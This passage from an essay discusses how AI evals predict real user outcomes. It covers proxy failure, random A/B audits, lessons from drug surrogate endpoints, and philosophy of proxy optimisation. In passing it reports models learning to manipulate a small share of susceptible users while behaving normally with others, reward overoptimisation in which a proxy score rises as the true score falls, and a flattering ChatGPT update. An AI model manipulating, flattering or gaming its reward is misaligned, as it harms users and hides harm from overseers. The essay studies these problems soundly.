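In Schultzberg's example, an AI system answers customer support requests. The eval measures how many sampled replies resolve the request correctly. The real outcome is how many customers need no human help and don't get in touch again within seven days. Across past changes, the R² between the two is 0.6. The company would ship a change that improves the eval by at least 2.94 percentage points, drop one that worsens it by at least 3.02, and test everything in between. An improvement of 2 points leaves about a 19% chance that customers don't benefit, so the company would run an A/B test, as it would for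 about 80% of changes.

A biased grader can make an improvement look like a loss. In another of Schultzberg's examples, the new version is 2 points better, but the grading model is slightly worse at recognising good answers written in the new version's style. If the grader misses an extra 3% of them, the eval shows a loss of 0.25 points. Running more test questions makes that estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

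Schultzberg also tried the method on data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article. An AI model rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the real outcome was how many people clicked. Across 183 headline changes, the R² was only 0.023. The rule would have required an improvement of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so no changes were shipped and all of them were sent to an A/B test.

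That is the right result if clicks are what matters, but a clear headline may serve readers better than one that gets more clicks. The eval could then be a better measure of readers' welfare than the "real" outcome is. The method has this problem in general, because Schultzberg's examples of real outcomes are engagement, revenue and the share of requests resolved. Even an eval that predicts engagement perfectly is only as good a guide to welfare as engagement is.

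A company that uses the rule to ship its best-scoring changes without A/B tests also stops learning whether high scores still go with real benefits. Schultzberg simulated a product in which large gains in eval scores stopped helping users partway through. The share of shipped changes that did no good or did harm rose to 31%, although the rule was supposed to cap it at 10%. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulations, whereas running A/B tests on a random 40% of the shipped changes detected it in 96%.

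These random audits don't delay a release, because the company can ship the change to most users and withhold it from a small group for comparison. Medicine has no close equivalent. If regulators audited a random sample of regular drug approvals based on surrogates, the results would show whether the surrogates still predict clinical benefit, though drug trials cost far more than A/B tests.

### Where AI differs from medicine

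Drugs can change how patients judge their own health, but nobody adjusts a drug every day to get better ratings, as developers can with an AI model. Such training strengthens any behaviour that raises ratings, including behaviour that changes what users want or believe. Williams and colleagues (2025) trained models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models learned to manipulate susceptible users, even when these were only 2% of the total. The models behaved normally with everyone else, so a check on average users would probably have missed the manipulation.

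AI training also optimizes its measure harder than medicine does. A drug company chooses among a limited number of molecules, and a doctor can change only the drug or the dose. Training samples huge numbers of responses and shifts the model towards those that score best. Gao and colleagues (2023) trained models to raise a score that imitated a more reliable one. Both scores rose at first, but with further training the reliable score fell while the imitation kept rising.

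Fast release can spread a harmful change quickly, but it can also make the change quicker to detect and reverse. OpenAI's flattering update reached ChatGPT's users within about two days, whereas encainide and flecainide took years to reach 200,000 Americans. But OpenAI also saw the problem within days and could restore the old version in about 24 hours. CAST took almost two years to show that the heart drugs were killing people, and withdrawing the drugs could not reverse those deaths.

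The most important difference may be that medicine could count deaths. Dependence on a chatbot or a gradual loss of friends has no equally clear endpoint, and people disagree about how bad these harms are. Researchers could count suicides or psychiatric admissions among users, but these are rare, and counting them would miss most of the ways a chatbot can make a life worse.

AI companies do have one large advantage in that they can randomise users cheaply. Suppose a serious harm affects 1 user in 10,000 each year and a new model raises that rate by 20%. By the formula used for survival trials, a study would need to follow about 8.6 million people for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. No drug trial could enrol that many, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could. It would need their consent and a way to link its records with health data, and it would have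 to want to know the result. Models also change so often that the result might apply to a product no longer in use.

### What is wrong with pursuing a proxy?

Philosophers disagree about why it is bad to pursue a proxy, a simplified measure of something valuable. C. Thi Nguyen calls the problem "value capture". In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth describes this as the view that the measure distorts what people care about. Neth agrees that something goes wrong but thinks distortion can't settle the matter, because a crude measure may still be the best available guide to a decision. Neth focuses instead on "proxy failure", in which pursuing the measure makes outcomes worse.

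In one of Neth's examples, the value of the world is the sum of happiness, x, and beauty, y. Resources are limited, so 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. Only happiness is easy to measure, so people try to maximise that. The table shows one possible route, starting with x and y both at 3.

| Happiness (measured) | Beauty (unmeasured) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
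| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

While there are spare resources, more happiness makes the world better. After that, each gain in happiness is worth less than the beauty lost to achieve it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) proved that in models of this kind, maximising the proxy eventually drives everything the proxy leaves out to the lowest possible level. Neth adds that the world ends up worse than it started if completely losing something left out would outweigh any possible gain elsewhere. The world doesn't always end up worse. If happiness and beauty both start at 2, the same process raises their total from 4 to 4.25.

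The proof describes only where the process ends, and people may stop it long before then. Doctors who treat high blood pressure, for example, aim for a moderate level rather than the lowest possible one.

The Newark case suggests that Neth is right to separate the two problems. The transplant director knew his plan was unethical, so the survival target seems to have changed what he did without fully changing what he valued, though the family was wronged either way. Nguyen's concern applies better to staff who no longer notice a conflict, or to chatbot users who come to prefer flattery. On a simple desire theory, those users might even count as better off because they get what they want.

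Neth considers several remedies. Developers can replace a proxy when it stops working, or use several at once, but they may still miss things that nobody can measure. They can also stop when outcomes start to get worse, if they can tell. CAST's safety board could stop the trial because it was counting deaths, and OpenAI could withdraw its update quickly because flattery is visible in the text. If a model slowly made its users more dependent while their ratings stayed high, developers would have no such signal unless they had kept a comparison group and asked those users about their lives.
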